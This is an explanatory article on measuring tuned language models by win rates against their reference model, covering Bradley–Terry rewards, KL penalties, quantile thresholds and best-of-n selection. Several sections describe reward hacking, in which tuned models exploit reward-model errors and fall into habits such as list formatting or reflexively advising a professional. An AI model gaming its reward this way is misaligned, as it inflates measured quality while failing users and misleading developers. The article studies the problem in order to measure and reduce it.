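# Win rates against random and high-reward responses from the reference model

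## Why compare a tuned model with the model it started from?

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which one language model's response beats another's. Developers who tune a model to score well on a reward often compare it with the untuned version. They give both versions the same prompts and count how often the tuned version gives the better response. Some researchers use a harder test, counting how often the tuned model's response meets a standard that only, say, the top 15% of the untuned model's responses meet.

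The untuned version is the *reference model*. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and developers then usually train it further on examples of good responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) describes the SFT model as both the starting point for tuning and the fixed point from which researchers measure how far the tuned model has moved.

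### Learning a reward from comparisons

People find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an excellent one themselves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual way of exploiting this. The SFT model produces two responses to a prompt, a person chooses one, and a second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each response a single number. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. For a prompt x, responses y₁ and y₂ and a reward r,

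P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

Only the gap enters the formula. Take any function c of the prompt alone and define a new reward r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂),

so r and r′ predict every human choice with the same probability, and no amount of comparison data can tell them apart. If a response about tax law scores 2 and a poem scores 5, it does not follow that the poem is the better response to its prompt. The whole difference may be c(x).

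The scores of trained reward models do vary a lot from prompt to prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured the share of score variation that lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. It ranged from 0.34 to 0.64 for six open reward models on the HelpSteer2 dataset, but was about zero for human ratings of the same prompts. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports a more troubling case, in which a reward model scored the same response under two prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. Responses written for the "white" version of a prompt scored 0.331 higher under that version than under the "black" one, and responses written for the "black" version also scored higher under the "white" one, by 0.153. Comparing responses within one prompt removes any offset that is the same for every response,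 but not the difference between 0.331 and 0.153, which depends on the response.

The offset does evidently carry some information about which prompts received good answers, although the Bradley–Terry formula does not require it to. On the older HelpSteer dataset, where human ratings do vary somewhat by prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top-scoring 30% of all responses, then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the mean score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. The subtraction changed no ranking within any prompt, but the second selection was worse by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. This information may be useful for filtering a dataset across prompts, but it isn't needed to compare two models on the same prompts.

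### Tuning with a penalty

With a reward model in hand, developers adjust the language model to raise its expected reward, minus a charge for moving away from the reference model. Writing π for the tuned model and π₀ for the reference model, they maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y is a response from π and β sets the size of the charge. The KL divergence is the average, over the tuned model's own responses, of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x). With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A model identical to its reference has a KL of zero. One that returns only the better half of ten equally likely responses gives each of those five twice its old probability, which costs ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Returning the single best response every time costs ln 10, about 2.3 nats.

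Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the charge. The reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it learned from, and without a penalty the tuned model tends to collapse onto a few high-reward answers. They also write down the exact solution, which is to reweight the reference model:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

An offset c(x) multiplies every term for a prompt by the same factor, exp(c(x) / β), which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. So the offset has no effect on the ideal tuned model either, and no part of the procedure determines it.

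### Two ways to set the opponent

Suppose the reference model answers one prompt ten times and a reward model scores the answers, from worst to best:

−1.2, −0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 2.0, 3.4.

A tuned model now produces a response that scores 1.7. It outscores eight of the ten, so its *quantile rank* is 0.8, and 0.8 is also its chance of beating one reference response picked at random. Averaging that chance over the tuned model's responses and over prompts gives the *random-sample win rate*. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, define it with ties counting half:

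W(π) = P(s(x, y) > s(x, y′)) + ½ · P(s(x, y) = s(x, y′)), with y from π and y′ from π₀.

Here s is the reward used for scoring. It can be replaced by a judge, which is a person or a prompted language model that sees both responses and picks one. W is then the share of pairs in which the judge picks the tuned model's response.

The *quantile win rate* replaces the random opponent with a fixed bar. Let Q(x, q) be the q-quantile of the rewards that the reference model's responses to x receive. Then

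W(π, q) = P(s(x, y) > Q(x, q)), with y from π.

In the example, the 85th quantile is 2.0, the lowest of the ten scores that is at least as high as 85% of them. The response that scored 1.7 is below this threshold, so it counts as a loss. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, used this threshold for helpfulness alongside a judge's comparison with random SFT responses. The two win rates have different baselines. The reference model would score 0.5 against its own random samples but only about 0.15 against its own 85th quantile, so a quantile win rate of 0.3 can be a real improvement. The offset c(x) affects neither measure, because it shifts the tuned response's score, the random opponent's score and the threshold by the same amount.

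### The trouble with mean reward

A simpler summary would be the tuned model's average score. The offset makes that average meaningless on its own, but we can still compare two models that answer the same prompts, because the offsets add the same amount to both averages and cancel when we subtract one from the other. The more serious problem is how the average weighs responses. Here are two invented tuned models, each with four responses to the prompt above.

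| Model | Scores | Mean reward | Random-sample win rate | Win rate against the 85th quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | the ten above | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| A | 0.7, 1.3, 1.7, 2.3 | 1.50 | 0.725 | 0.25 |
| B | −0.5, −0.5, 0.0, 8.0 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

(The reference model has 0.10 in the last column instead of the expected 0.15 because it has only ten responses.) Model B has the highest mean but would lose most comparisons with the model it started from, because one response at 8.0 offsets three bad ones in the mean. The quantile win rate cannot distinguish A from B here, which is one reason to report the random-sample win rate as well.

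A score of 8.0 might reflect a superb response, but Bradley–Terry rewards are log-odds, which keep growing long after a reader would stop noticing any improvement. Wang and colleagues consider two responses that beat a decent reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. Their rewards differ by about 2.3, the same as the difference between a response that wins 50% of its comparisons and one that wins 91%. The mean reward treats these two improvements as equally valuable. A learned reward model also probably can't tell 99% from 99.9%, so the mean gives full weight to the least reliable scores.

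Sriraman and Block raise the more basic objection that if people only supply comparisons, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering it implies. Doubling every reward doubles the mean reward but doesn't change the best response to each prompt or either win rate. They grant that expected reward and win rate agree up to a constant factor when the reward can only be 0 or 1, as with a maths answer that is right or wrong.

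*f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) still describes the standard training objective as maximizing expected reward while keeping the model near the reference model. Developers therefore commonly train on expected reward but report win rates.

### The argument that only win rate counts

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, go further and claim to prove that win rate, in a broad sense, is the only evaluation that preference data alone can support. They start from the contents of such data: a distribution of prompts, two sources of responses, and the probability that people prefer one response to the other. An evaluation computes a number from a model, an opponent (which they call the anchor), and these prompts and preferences. They require it to meet two conditions.

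The first condition is preference-consistency. When there is only one prompt, and the model always gives one response while the anchor always gives another, the evaluation's score must be a strictly increasing function h of the probability that people prefer the model's response. An evaluation that fails this condition can give a higher score to a model whose responses people like less.

The second requirement, prevalence-consistency, is that each comparison counts in proportion to how often it would occur. If a model behaves like model 1 30% of the time and like model 2 the other 70%, its number must be 0.3 times model 1's number plus 0.7 times model 2's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of anchors.

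The proof is short. Preference-consistency fixes the value of every single comparison, and any discrete distribution of prompts, responses and opponents is a mixture of single comparisons, so prevalence-consistency leaves only a weighted average:

E[h(P(y beats y₀ | x))], over prompts x, model responses y and anchor responses y₀.

With h(p) = p this is the ordinary win rate. Other choices of h stretch some differences in probability and compress others.

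That freedom in choosing h makes the result weaker against mean reward than it first appears. If h is the log-odds function and people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the expression becomes the tuned model's mean reward minus the anchor's, so mean reward meets both conditions, as Zhang and Ranganath acknowledge. They object that choices need not follow the formula, which is quite demanding. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, for example, A must beat C about 78% of the time. Their experiments suggest when the formula may fail. On OpenAssistant data, where annotators rank all the responses to a prompt together, a Bradley–Terry reward model predicted preferences with 82.8% accuracy, against 80.5% for a model that sees both responses at once and need not obey the formula. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which come as separate pairs, the Bradley–Terry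 model did worse, with 81.4% against 85.2%. The proposition therefore rules out mean reward only where Bradley–Terry fails. Where the formula holds, arguments against mean reward have to rest on the log-odds scale and on errors in the learned reward.

The argument also assumes that only the preference data matters, which leaves out factual accuracy that raters cannot check and the harm from a rare disaster. A developer worried about rare but very bad responses need not accept prevalence-consistency, because it excludes any measure of the worst case by definition. The argument also does not specify an opponent, so the evaluator must choose one.

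The quantile win rate, viewed as a function of the whole reference model, breaks the mixture rule for anchors, because the 85th quantile of a mixture of two models is not generally the mixture of their 85th quantiles. But one can also treat the response at the quantile as the anchor. The quantile win rate is then an ordinary win rate against one strong, fixed response per prompt, with the scoring reward used in place of people's preferences. Viewed this way, it is consistent with the theorem, though the theorem gives no reason to choose the 85th quantile over any other.

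### Why the distance from the reference model goes on the axis

A win rate alone doesn't show how much the tuned model had to change to achieve it. In the ten-response example, a model that returns only the better half wins 75% of its contests with a random reference response, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.69 nats. A model that always returns the top response wins 95%, but its divergence is 2.3 nats and it has lost all variety. When two tuning methods stop at different distances from the reference model, the one with the higher win rate may only have had a smaller β and so moved further. Researchers therefore train each method at several values of β and plot win rate against KL divergence to compare methods at equal distance. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that estimating the divergence takes only unlabelled responses from the tuned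 model. Chen and colleagues describe the older version of this plot, with reward on the vertical axis, as a heuristic for how well a model learns preferences without unlearning what it knew, and they doubt that reward is a good measure of success.

The plot also shows *over-optimisation*, or reward hacking, in which the training reward keeps rising but real quality stops improving or falls. A reward model learns from typical responses and makes tolerable errors on them. Tuning searches for the highest-scoring responses, and the further it moves the model from the reference model, the more of the responses it finds are ones the reward model overrates. The training reward can't show this problem, because tuning directly increases that reward. A win rate can show it if the win rate comes from a judge or from a separate scoring reward that tuning never used. That win rate climbs with KL at first,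 then flattens, and past some distance may fall while the training reward is still rising.

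## How were the two win rates used in practice?

Wang and colleagues presented an early study on small models at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. The study mainly compared two training rewards, the raw Bradley–Terry reward and a version of it that levels off once a response is good enough. They tuned a series of models on each and used both win rates to test whether the alteration helped.

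### A reward that levels off

The altered reward follows from a definition of what tuning should achieve. Wang and colleagues want the tuned model to behave like the reference model with its bad responses removed. They call a response good if people would prefer it to one chosen response to the same prompt, such as a polite refusal. Let t(x) be the reward of that chosen response, and let G be the event that y is good. By Bayes' rule,

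P(y | x, G) ∝ π₀(y | x) · P(G | x, y).

Raising the last factor to the power 1/β controls how strongly tuning favours good responses. The target is then

π₀(y | x) · P(G | x, y)^(1/β).

This matches the exact solution for training with a KL penalty, π₀(y | x) · exp(u(x, y) / β), when the reward u is the logarithm of P(G | x, y). If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that probability is σ(r(x, y) − t(x)), so

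u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − t(x)).

This is the log-sigmoid-centred (LSC) transformation. The slope of u with respect to r is close to 1 well below the threshold t(x), 0.5 at the threshold, and about 0.05 three units above it. An offset c(x) cancels because it appears in both r and t.

To see what this does to the tuned model, return to the two responses that win 99% and 99.9% of their comparisons, here against the chosen response. Suppose that the reference model gives them equal probability and that β is 1. With the raw reward, the tuned model favours the second response by the ratio of the odds:

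(0.999 / 0.001) / (0.99 / 0.01) = 999 / 99 ≈ 10.

The transformed reward favours a response with a 99.9% chance of winning over one with a 99% chance by the ratio of the probabilities, 0.999 / 0.99 ≈ 1.01. The two rewards hardly differ for responses that rarely win. Going from a 1% chance of winning to a 10% chance multiplies a response's relative probability by 11 with the raw reward and by 10 with the transformed one. So the transformation removes most of the incentive to improve responses that are already good but keeps nearly all the incentive to fix bad ones.

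Subtracting t(x) and applying the log-sigmoid both matter. Wang and colleagues found that subtracting t(x) without the log-sigmoid did not change helpfulness results, as the theory predicts for an offset that depends only on the prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid with a threshold of 0 for every prompt gave worse results than the raw reward. The zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward is arbitrary for each prompt, so a fixed threshold of 0 may be far too easy to exceed on one prompt and out of reach on another.

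### Models, data and penalties

Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, which have about 44,000 and 42,000 comparisons. Each comparison contains the start of a conversation, two candidate replies and a label showing which reply a person preferred. They trained the reward model on half of each dataset and kept the other half for tuning the language model. The reward model was T5-base, a Google text model with 220 million parameters, and the language model was PaLM-2-XXS, from Google's PaLM 2 family.

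The reference model in every experiment, including those on harmlessness, was PaLM-2-XXS after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred replies in the helpfulness data. It may have been easier to beat in the harmlessness tests because it had learned from replies that people chose for being helpful.

Wang and colleagues tuned the models with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the model changes at each update. They trained 28 models, using each reward with eight penalty strengths for helpfulness and six for harmlessness. Converted to the β used here, the helpfulness penalties ranged from about 0.09 to 0.29 for the raw reward and from about 0.02 to 0.14 for the transformed one. The transformed reward needs a weaker penalty to reach the same KL divergence, because a response already well above the threshold gains little from further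 change. They therefore compared the two rewards at equal KL divergence, not at equal β.

The training threshold t(x) differed by property. For harmlessness, it was based on variations of "I can't answer that", a response that is hard to fault on safety. A refusal is a poor standard for helpfulness, so the helpfulness threshold was the 85th percentile of the reference model's rewards for the prompt, estimated from 64 sampled responses.

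### One judge and one scoring reward

The judge for the random-sample win rate was a larger, instruction-tuned PaLM 2 model. It was given a prompt, one response from the tuned model and one from the SFT model, and was instructed to compare them in a sentence and then name the more helpful (or more harmless) one. Language models often favour a response because it comes first or second, so Wang and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, sampled eight verdicts per order and took the majority of the sixteen.

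A majority vote discards the margin, so a response that wins nine of the sixteen verdicts counts the same as one that wins all sixteen. If the tuned model won every pair by nine to seven, its win rate would be 100%, although only 56% of the individual verdicts would favour it. A judge that always picked the first response would produce an eight-to-eight tie, and Wang and colleagues do not say how they settled ties.

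For the quantile win rate, responses were scored by a second Bradley–Terry reward model, the larger T5-XXL, which was trained on the same preference data but not used in tuning. A response won on helpfulness if its T5-XXL score exceeded the 85th quantile of the SFT model's scores for that prompt, and on harmlessness if it exceeded the 95th. The SFT model itself would pass the harmlessness test only about 5% of the time. The two evaluations use different scorers as well as different opponents, so a gap between their results may not be due to the choice of opponent.

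Wang and colleagues say they chose the 85th and 95th quantiles to make winning hard enough to show a gap between training methods. This is sensible, because if nearly every response from both tuned models beats the SFT median, their win rates against the median will barely differ. But choosing thresholds to show a gap also means that the gap in their main plots may be larger than it would be at most other thresholds. They do not explain why harmlessness needed a higher threshold than helpfulness. A plausible reason is that models tuned to match a refusal would pass a lower harmlessness threshold too easily.

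Wang and colleagues report that their results are consistent across other quantiles. The main plots use the 85th percentile for helpfulness and the 95th for harmlessness. With the extra plots in the appendix, both properties have results at the 50th, 75th, 85th and 95th percentiles, and the transformed reward is reported to have a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence at each. These results support the ranking of the two methods for thresholds from the median upwards. They include no threshold in the lower half of the reference model's distribution, where a failure to repair bad responses would be easiest to see.

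On both evaluations, models tuned on the transformed reward did better than models tuned on the raw reward at every KL divergence that Wang and colleagues compared. They present these results as curves, with no table of win rates. The ranking is more credible because a prompted judge and a trained reward model both gave the same ranking. This is particularly useful for helpfulness, where the quantile win rate might favour the transformed reward because the training and scoring thresholds are both 85th quantiles.

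### Fewer extreme scores and fewer stock phrases

A higher win rate could come from better typical responses, from fewer terrible ones, or from a habit that happens to raise the score. To investigate, Wang and colleagues compared models tuned on each reward, paired so that both had about the same KL divergence. The divergence was about 18 nats for the helpfulness pair and about 7 for the harmlessness pair. They subtracted the SFT median for each prompt from the responses' training rewards and plotted histograms of the differences.

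The transformed reward produced a narrower histogram, with fewer very low and very high scores. The paper interprets the drop in very low scores as less underfitting, meaning that tuning left fewer prompts without improvement, and the drop in very high scores as less reward hacking. The histograms are good evidence of less underfitting, at least as measured by the training reward. They are weaker evidence of less reward hacking, since an excellent response would also get a very high score.

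In the appendix, Wang and colleagues examined reward hacking more directly. They sorted responses into 20 bins by training reward and plotted the quartiles of the T5-XXL scores within each bin. If the training reward were accurate, responses in higher bins would also get higher T5-XXL scores. They report over-optimisation in these plots, and the transformation reduced it most visibly among responses with the largest training rewards. But the two reward models learned from the same preference data, so an error they share would not show up.

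Wang and colleagues also counted two shortcuts, which are features that raise the reward without making the response better. On helpfulness, models tuned on the raw reward often formatted their answers as lists. On harmlessness, their responses often recommended consulting a professional, whatever the question. Wang and colleagues found the second shortcut by running a topic model, a statistical tool that groups words that often occur together, on responses from a raw-reward model at a KL divergence of about 14. They took the profession-related terms from the 50 most frequent words in the dominant topic (therapist, professional, doctor, psychologist, counselor, lawyer and police) and counted the responses that contained any of them.

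Both shortcuts were much rarer in models tuned on the transformed reward. The word count is crude because it includes appropriate advice, such as telling someone with chest pain to see a doctor. It also covers only a habit that Wang and colleagues had already identified in the raw-reward model, so they could have missed a different habit peculiar to the transformed-reward models. Still, recommending a therapist in answer to unrelated questions is a real fault, and a win rate alone would not have revealed it.

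### Beating the median on two properties at once

The second half of the study is about models that should be both helpful and harmless. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, in *Reward Model Aggregation*, a workshop paper from 2023, had already proposed combining rewards through logical operations and stressed the choice of reference values. In the 2024 study, the combined reward is the sum of the two transformed rewards:

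log σ(r₁ − t₁) + log σ(r₂ − t₂).

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. If the judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent given the prompt and response, this product is the probability that the response is good on both.

For example, two responses might be judged on two properties, with a separate standard for each. The first beats each standard 90% of the time. The second beats one 45% of the time and the other 99% of the time. The raw rewards sum to about 4.4 for both responses, so raw-reward tuning favours neither. The chance of being good on both properties is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the first and 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45 for the second, so the transformed reward favours the first by a factor of about 1.8.

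The evaluation has the same form as this training goal. A response wins only if its T5-XXL scores are above the SFT medians for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so a large gain in helpfulness can't make up for a harmlessness score below the median.

If the two scores were independent across the reference model's responses to a prompt, the reference model would pass this test 25% of the time. But Wang and colleagues note that the two rewards are anti-correlated in the initial model, so the true figure is probably lower. For example, it would be about 17% if the scores were jointly normal with a correlation of −0.5. A combined win rate of 30% would then be nearly double the starting level, but it would look like a small gain to someone who assumed a starting level of 25%.

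They ran this test with PPO, using prompts only from the helpfulness data, and with best-of-n, which draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest combined reward. They varied n from 1 to 191. At n = 1 there is no selection, so the result is the reference model's own pass rate, which is the missing baseline. For best-of-n they set both training thresholds at the SFT median, and for PPO they raised the helpfulness threshold to the 75th quantile.

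The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw rewards. Wang and colleagues tried nine weights and reported those that did best on the evaluation, which favors the baseline. The transformed reward still did better, both in best-of-n and in PPO. In best-of-n, the KL divergence from the reference model was at most ln 191, about 5.3 nats, and they saw little reward hacking at such distances. They attribute the gain in best-of-n mainly to the requirement that a response do well on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The gap was wider with PPO at high KL divergence, which they attribute to the raw-reward models exploiting errors in the reward models. Summing raw rewards made that problem worse because it encouraged very high harmlessness scores, and the model then exploited the helpfulness reward more to keep the helpfulness score up.

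### A less favourable test of the transformation

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested the LSC transformation on another model, Gemma2-2B, and another dataset, UltraFeedback. They kept the 85th quantile as the training threshold but evaluated with an ordinary random-sample win rate. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, compared each tuned model's responses with the SFT model's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The length-controlled figures correct for judges' preference for long responses. The last column is the overall score on MT-Bench, a benchmark where the same judge grades responses.

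| Training reward | Win rate vs SFT | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50% | 50% | 4.56 |
| Raw | 0.37% | 0.10% | 1.93 |
| LSC | 53.79% | 47.56% | 4.82 |
| Fu and colleagues' own method | – | 70.81% | 5.06 |

The transformation prevented the collapse that the raw reward caused, but it produced little or no improvement over the starting model. The trained model's responses averaged 1,556 in length, against 899 for the SFT model, and correcting for length turned a narrow win into a narrow loss. During training, the win rate on a test set fell while the training reward kept rising, which is the over-optimisation that the transformation was supposed to reduce.

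Fu and colleagues did better by averaging σ(r − r′) over the rewards r′ of several reference-model responses. This average, which they used as the training reward, is the reward model's prediction of the win rate against random responses from that reference model. It stays between 0 and 1, whereas the LSC reward has no lower limit.

Fu and colleagues' test does not refute the 2024 result, because it does not compare models at equal KL divergence. Their default penalty strength was 0.005, well below the smallest value that Wang and colleagues used, and a weaker penalty lets a model move further from its reference model. This comparison of penalties is only rough, because the two studies' rewards have different scales. Fu and colleagues also found that strengthening the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 raised the raw-reward model's win rate. The transformation may help at moderate distances from the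 reference model but fail to prevent over-optimisation at larger distances.

### What later papers report

The win rate against random samples from the starting model remains common. *reWordBench* (2025), a study of how reward models respond to rewordings, used it to check two alignment methods, best-of-64 selection and fine-tuning on the selected responses. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct as judge, the resulting systems won 60% to 80% of comparisons with the SFT model. If the reward used for selection had also been used for judging, best-of-64 would have won about 98% of the time, because the best of 64 samples beats a fresh one in 64 cases out of 65.

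Papers differ in how they count ties, and this can change the win rate a lot. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that four language-model judges preferred the tuned model to its base in 56.7% to 62.0% of comparisons. Human annotators, by majority vote, preferred the tuned model in 50.7%, preferred the base model in 8.7%, and called the rest ties. Counting each tie as half a win raises the human figure to 71%. The paper treats the human result as a diagnostic check because the annotators were not experts and the sample was small.

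Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) give both kinds of figure in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. Their transformation also reduces the value of further gains above a threshold and penalises low scores more heavily, and they tested it on the same Anthropic data. The opponent was a model tuned on the plain sum of the rewards, so their figures measure the benefit of the transformation, not the total gain from tuning. On harmlessness, the transformed-reward model won 75% of the comparisons that had a winner, but scored 0.61 with ties counted as half. Together, these figures imply that about 56% of comparisons were ties, and that the model won about a third of all comparisons and lost about a ninth.

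*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) warns against ranking tuned models by their win rates against a shared reference model. The paper compares several tuned models with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In one setting, a model with only supervised fine-tuning won 522 of 800 comparisons, and a model trained further with a reward inferred from human examples won 599. These counts do not establish that the second model would beat the first. Suppose model A always produces a response at the reference model's 70th percentile, while model B produces a response better than all the reference model's responses 65% of the time and worse than all of them otherwise. A has the higher random-sample win rate, 70% to B's 65%, yet B beats A in 65% of direct comparisons.

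Other evaluations compare the tuned model with an outside model instead of the starting model. Sriraman and Block point out that benchmarks in the style of AlpacaEval often use a strong one, such as GPT-4. This measures tuned models against a common standard, but a high score may come more from a good starting model than from the tuning.

The quantile win rate seems to be rare. A limited search found no later paper that reports one, though it did not cover all the work on best-of-n or on training for several objectives. The ideas behind it are more common in training. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a response's quantile rank among reference-model responses as the training reward, but its results tables give average rewards, with and without a correction for length. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to exceed reward thresholds drawn uniformly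 between 0 and 1, on tasks such as navigating mazes and speeding up code. Those thresholds don't depend on how good the starting model is, so passing one does not mean beating any particular share of the reference model's responses.

Quantile win rates may be less popular partly because they are harder to compute. A judge needs only one response from each model per prompt and no numerical reward. A quantile win rate requires a trustworthy scoring reward and enough reference-model responses to locate the threshold for every prompt.

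## What does each win rate show about the best and worst responses?

When the same reward decides both comparisons, the random-sample win rate is the average of the quantile win rates over all quantiles from 0 to 1. This relationship doesn't apply directly to the results of Wang and colleagues, because they used a prompted judge for random samples and a reward model for quantiles. The calculations below assume a single scoring reward.

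### From quantile ranks to a curve

Take one prompt, and suppose for now that no two responses get the same score. Let U be the quantile rank of a response from the tuned model. The response scores above the reference model's q-quantile exactly when U is greater than q, so the quantile win rate is

W(q) = P(U > q).

The *win-rate curve* plots W(q) for every q. For the reference model, it is the straight line W(q) = 1 − q, because by definition 30% of the model's responses have a rank below 0.3, 60% have a rank below 0.6, and so on. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *InfAlign* that the distribution of these ranks does not depend on which reference model or reward the evaluator uses. The line 1 − q is therefore the right baseline for any prompt.

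A response with rank U beats a random reference response with probability U, which makes the random-sample win rate the mean of U. Any number U between 0 and 1 is also the length of the stretch of q values below it. Averaging that length over the tuned model's responses gives

E[U] = ∫₀¹ P(U > q) dq = ∫₀¹ W(q) dq.

The random-sample win rate is therefore the area under the win-rate curve. For the reference model this area is a triangle of size 0.5.

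We can check this with Model A from the earlier ten-response example, whose four responses had ranks of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The curve stays at 1 until q reaches 0.5, then drops by 0.25 at each rank. The area under it is 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.725, which matches the random-sample win rate in the earlier table.

### The same curve in medical testing

Medical statisticians use nearly the same plot, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, to judge diagnostic tests. A test gives each patient a score, and a doctor treats any score above a cut-off as a sign of illness. For each cut-off, the ROC curve plots the share of ill patients who score above it (the true positive rate) against the share of healthy patients who do (the false positive rate).

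Here, the tuned model's responses correspond to the ill patients and the reference model's to the healthy ones. If the cut-off is the reference model's 85th percentile, 15% of reference responses are above it, and the share of tuned responses above it is W(0.85). In general, the ROC curve's height at false positive rate p is W(1 − p), so the win-rate curve is the ROC curve read from right to left. Ledwina and Zagdański (2024), in *ODC and ROC curves, comparison curves, and stochastic dominance*, also describe the ordinal dominance curve, which Bamber introduced in 1975. Its height at each q is 1 − W(q).

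The area has the same two interpretations in medicine. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* describes it as the chance that a random ill patient scores higher than a random healthy one, or as the average true positive rate over all false positive rates. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* credits Hanley and McNeil with showing in 1982 that the area is equivalent to the Wilcoxon U statistic, which is a standard way to compare two groups by ranks.

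The tuned model's rewards *stochastically dominate* the reference model's if W(q) is at least 1 − q for every q, meaning that the tuned model is at least as likely as the reference model to exceed any reward threshold. A random-sample win rate above 50% doesn't guarantee this, because W(q) can be well above 1 − q for some values of q and slightly below it for others.

In theory, tuning should produce dominance. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, observe that most tuning methods aim for a model that reweights the reference model by a non-decreasing function of the reward. Higher ranks are then at least as common as lower ones, so the curve falls slowly at first and faster later, and never goes below the straight line. *Estimation of a Likelihood Ratio Ordered Family of Distributions* (2020) gives the general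 result that the ROC curve is concave exactly when the ratio of the two probabilities rises with the score.

If a measured curve dips below 1 − q by more than sampling noise can explain, the tuned model is not such a reweighting under the scoring reward. Training may have stopped far from the ideal solution, or the training reward may rank the responses differently from the scoring reward.

### Best-of-n

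Best-of-n has a curve that anyone can work out exactly. The best of n responses has a rank of at most q only if all n of them do. Each does so with probability q, and the draws are independent, so

W(q) = 1 − qⁿ, and the area is 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give a shorter argument for the area in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If we draw n + 1 responses from the reference model, give n of them to best-of-n and use the other as the opponent, each response is equally likely to have the highest reward. Best-of-n therefore has the highest-reward response, and wins, n times out of n + 1.

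| n | Beats a random response | Beats the 85th quantile | Beats the 95th quantile | Falls in the reference model's bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 67% | 28% | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 80% | 48% | 19% | 0.01% |
| 16 | 94% | 93% | 56% | almost never |
| 64 | 98% | over 99.9% | 96% | almost never |

Since qⁿ is never larger than q, best-of-n dominates the reference model at every quantile. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) also proves this. But the improvement is uneven. With n = 4, only one response in 10,000 falls in the reference model's bottom tenth, while about 19% beat its 95th quantile. Taken alone, the 19% win rate could make selection seem to have little effect, even though it removes nearly all the worst responses.

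From n = 19 upwards, best-of-n beats the 85th quantile more often than it beats a random response, because a random response sometimes comes from the top few per cent. At n = 64, best-of-n loses to a random response about 1.5% of the time, but almost never selects a response below the 85th quantile.

### Ties and very likely responses

These formulas assume that every response has its own score and a tiny probability. Beirami and colleagues show how the formulas fail for a model with only two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Best-of-n returns the good output with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. But the good output ties with half of the reference model's responses, and a tie counts as half a win, so even a model that always returns it wins only 75% of the time. For n = 4, the win rate is 72%, while the formula gives 80%.

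More generally, they prove that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound and that the shortfall is at most

(n − 1)/2 · Σ π₀(y | x)²,

where the sum is the chance that two draws from the reference model are identical. For long answers this is negligible. If no response has a probability above 1 in 10,000, best-of-64 falls short by at most 0.3 percentage points. Gui and colleagues rely on this when they treat responses as continuous and obtain n/(n + 1) exactly. The approximation is poor for a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", where a few short answers have most of the probability. As n grows, the win rate approaches 1 − ε/2, where ε is the reference model's probability of giving the highest-scoring response. If that probability is 0.6, no amount of selection can raise the win rate above 70%.

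The same thing happens when different responses share a score. Suppose the reward for a maths problem is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference model is correct 80% of the time. A tuned model that is always correct beats the reference model's wrong answers and ties with its correct ones, so its win rate against a random sample is 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 60%, the highest any model could reach.

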